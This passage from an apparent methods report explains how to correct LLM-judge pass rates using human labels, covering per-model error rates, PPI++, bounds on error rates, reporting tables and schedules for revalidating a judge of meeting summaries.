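| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction made the mistake two to three times as large. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the better model higher, but it overestimated the difference, and one of its two intervals did not contain the true value.

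J was 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's. Both judges accepted at least 97% of Qwen's correct answers, compared with 75% of Gemma's. Bias towards a judge's own family doesn't explain this, because the Gemma judge also accepted a smaller share of Gemma's correct answers than of Qwen's.

Fiedler advises measuring J for each model and calculating a confidence interval for the difference. If the interval excludes zero, the models should not share error rates. On biology, the interval would have clearly excluded zero for both judges.

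Passing the check doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

Two models can have the same J and need different corrections. Suppose the judge passes 90% of A's good summaries and fails 70% of its bad ones, while both rates are 80% for B. J is 0.60 for both models. If half of B's summaries are good, the judge passes 50% of them, but correcting that pass rate with A's rates would give 33% instead of the true 50%. The company should therefore compare both error rates, not just J.

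Fiedler's data were exam answers from two small models, so these errors may be larger or smaller for meeting summaries. But the formula applies to any yes/no judge, and the company can't rule out the problem without labelling some of B's summaries.

### Labelling a sample from every model

The judge's error rates can differ between models because the models produce different kinds of text. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. These judges would therefore underrate an agent that works in many small steps.

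One remedy is to measure error rates separately for short and long texts, correct each group's score and combine the results. This takes many labels if there are many groups. When Ameur and colleagues divided simulated records into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools, 600 labels covered groups containing only 21% of the records, and 4,800 labels covered groups containing 80%. The average error fell from 19 points to 8.

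Having people label a random 12% of the records being scored reduced the average error to about 2 points. The method, which is closely related to PPI++, predicts each label from the judge's verdict, then uses the human labels to correct the predictions. People can label a larger share of some groups, as long as the probability of selection is known.

In another simulation with four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, and the largest bias was 24.5 points. With human labels on a random sample, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. Most of this evidence comes from simulated data, but the case for random sampling doesn't depend on the judge behaving the same way for every model.

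For the company, this means labelling a random sample of summaries from both A and B, preferably of the same meetings, and keeping each pair together when calculating the interval for the difference.

### When only limits on the error rates are known

The company may know the minimum performance of its judge without knowing the exact rates. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, derive limits on the true share from such minimums:

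(pass rate + minimum bad caught − 1) / minimum bad caught ≤ s ≤ pass rate / minimum good passed

Suppose the judge passes at least 83% of good summaries and fails at least 60% of bad ones, the lower ends of the company's two intervals. The judge failed 40% of the summaries, including at least 60% of the bad ones, so at most 67% of all summaries are bad (0.40/0.60) and at least 33% are good. It passed the other 60%, including at least 83% of the good ones, so at most 72% are good (0.60/0.83).

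A range of 33% to 72% is wide, but it needs few assumptions. Without any minimum, the true share could be anything from 0% to 100%, and adding more judges wouldn't narrow that range, because they could all make the same mistakes.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) make a single estimate more stable by limiting which error rates it can assume for the judge. Their method estimates the true share and the two error rates by finding the values that best fit all the data, with the error rates kept within a range estimated from the human labels. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, which makes a typical error about 5% smaller. Applying the method separately to groups with different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.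 The gains were largest with few labels. Wrong limits can introduce a bias that more data won't remove.

Sometimes the company only needs to know whether a model meets a standard. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the standard into a limit on the share of summaries the judge fails. Suppose the standard is that fewer than 20% of summaries are bad. If exactly 20% were bad, the judge would fail 0.10 × 80% + 0.70 × 20% = 22% of them. To allow for sampling error in the 1,000 graded and 200 labelled summaries, the model passes at the 5% significance level only if the judge fails fewer than about 17%. A fail rate of 17% corresponds to about 12% bad summaries, so a model with 15% would usually not pass, even though it meets the standard.

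### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the evaluation and see how much the correction changed the result. The company's report on model A could contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | Exact model version, settings and date of use |
| Instructions | Full prompt and all ten checks |
| Rule | All-must-pass |
| Summaries graded | 1,000 English meeting summaries by model A |
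| Human labels | 100 good and 100 bad summaries by model A, how people chose them, and the number excluded as ambiguous |
| Good passed | 90% (83% to 94%) |
| Bad caught | 70% (60% to 78%) |
| Raw pass rate | 60% |
| Corrected share of good summaries | 50% (39% to 60%), Rogan-Gladen |
| Known weakness | Caught only 21 of 60 dropped hedges |
| Next validation | A date, and the changes that would bring it forward |

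The main result should be the corrected share with its interval. The report should also state what the interval covers. This interval covers uncertainty from the limited numbers of graded and labelled summaries, but not from mistakes in the human labels.

A comparison of models should report the error rates for each model and state whether they share any labels. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models, rather than choosing the method that gives the most favourable result. The method should be fixed in advance, like the limits for accepting the judge.

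### When to validate again

Some changes require new human labels, while others only require running the judge again:

| Change | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| New judge version, prompt, checks or rule | Run the judge again on labelled summaries that nobody used for tuning |
| New evaluated model, or a new version of it | Label a sample of its summaries |
| New language, type of meeting or much longer transcripts | Label a sample of the new material |
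| New definition of a fault | Relabel the affected summaries, then run the judge again |

Error rates can also shift without an obvious cause, so the company should regularly label a small random sample. An ordinary 95% interval is designed to be checked once, and repeated checks make it more likely to miss the true value at least once. In 200 simulated series, Ameur and colleagues recalculated the interval after each of up to 3,000 items. It contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the series.

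A *confidence sequence*, a type of interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%, though it was wider. The guarantee applies to an unchanged model and independently drawn items, so the company has to start a new sequence whenever it updates the summarising model. If it prefers ordinary intervals, it should decide in advance how many summaries to label and look at the result only after people have labelled them all.
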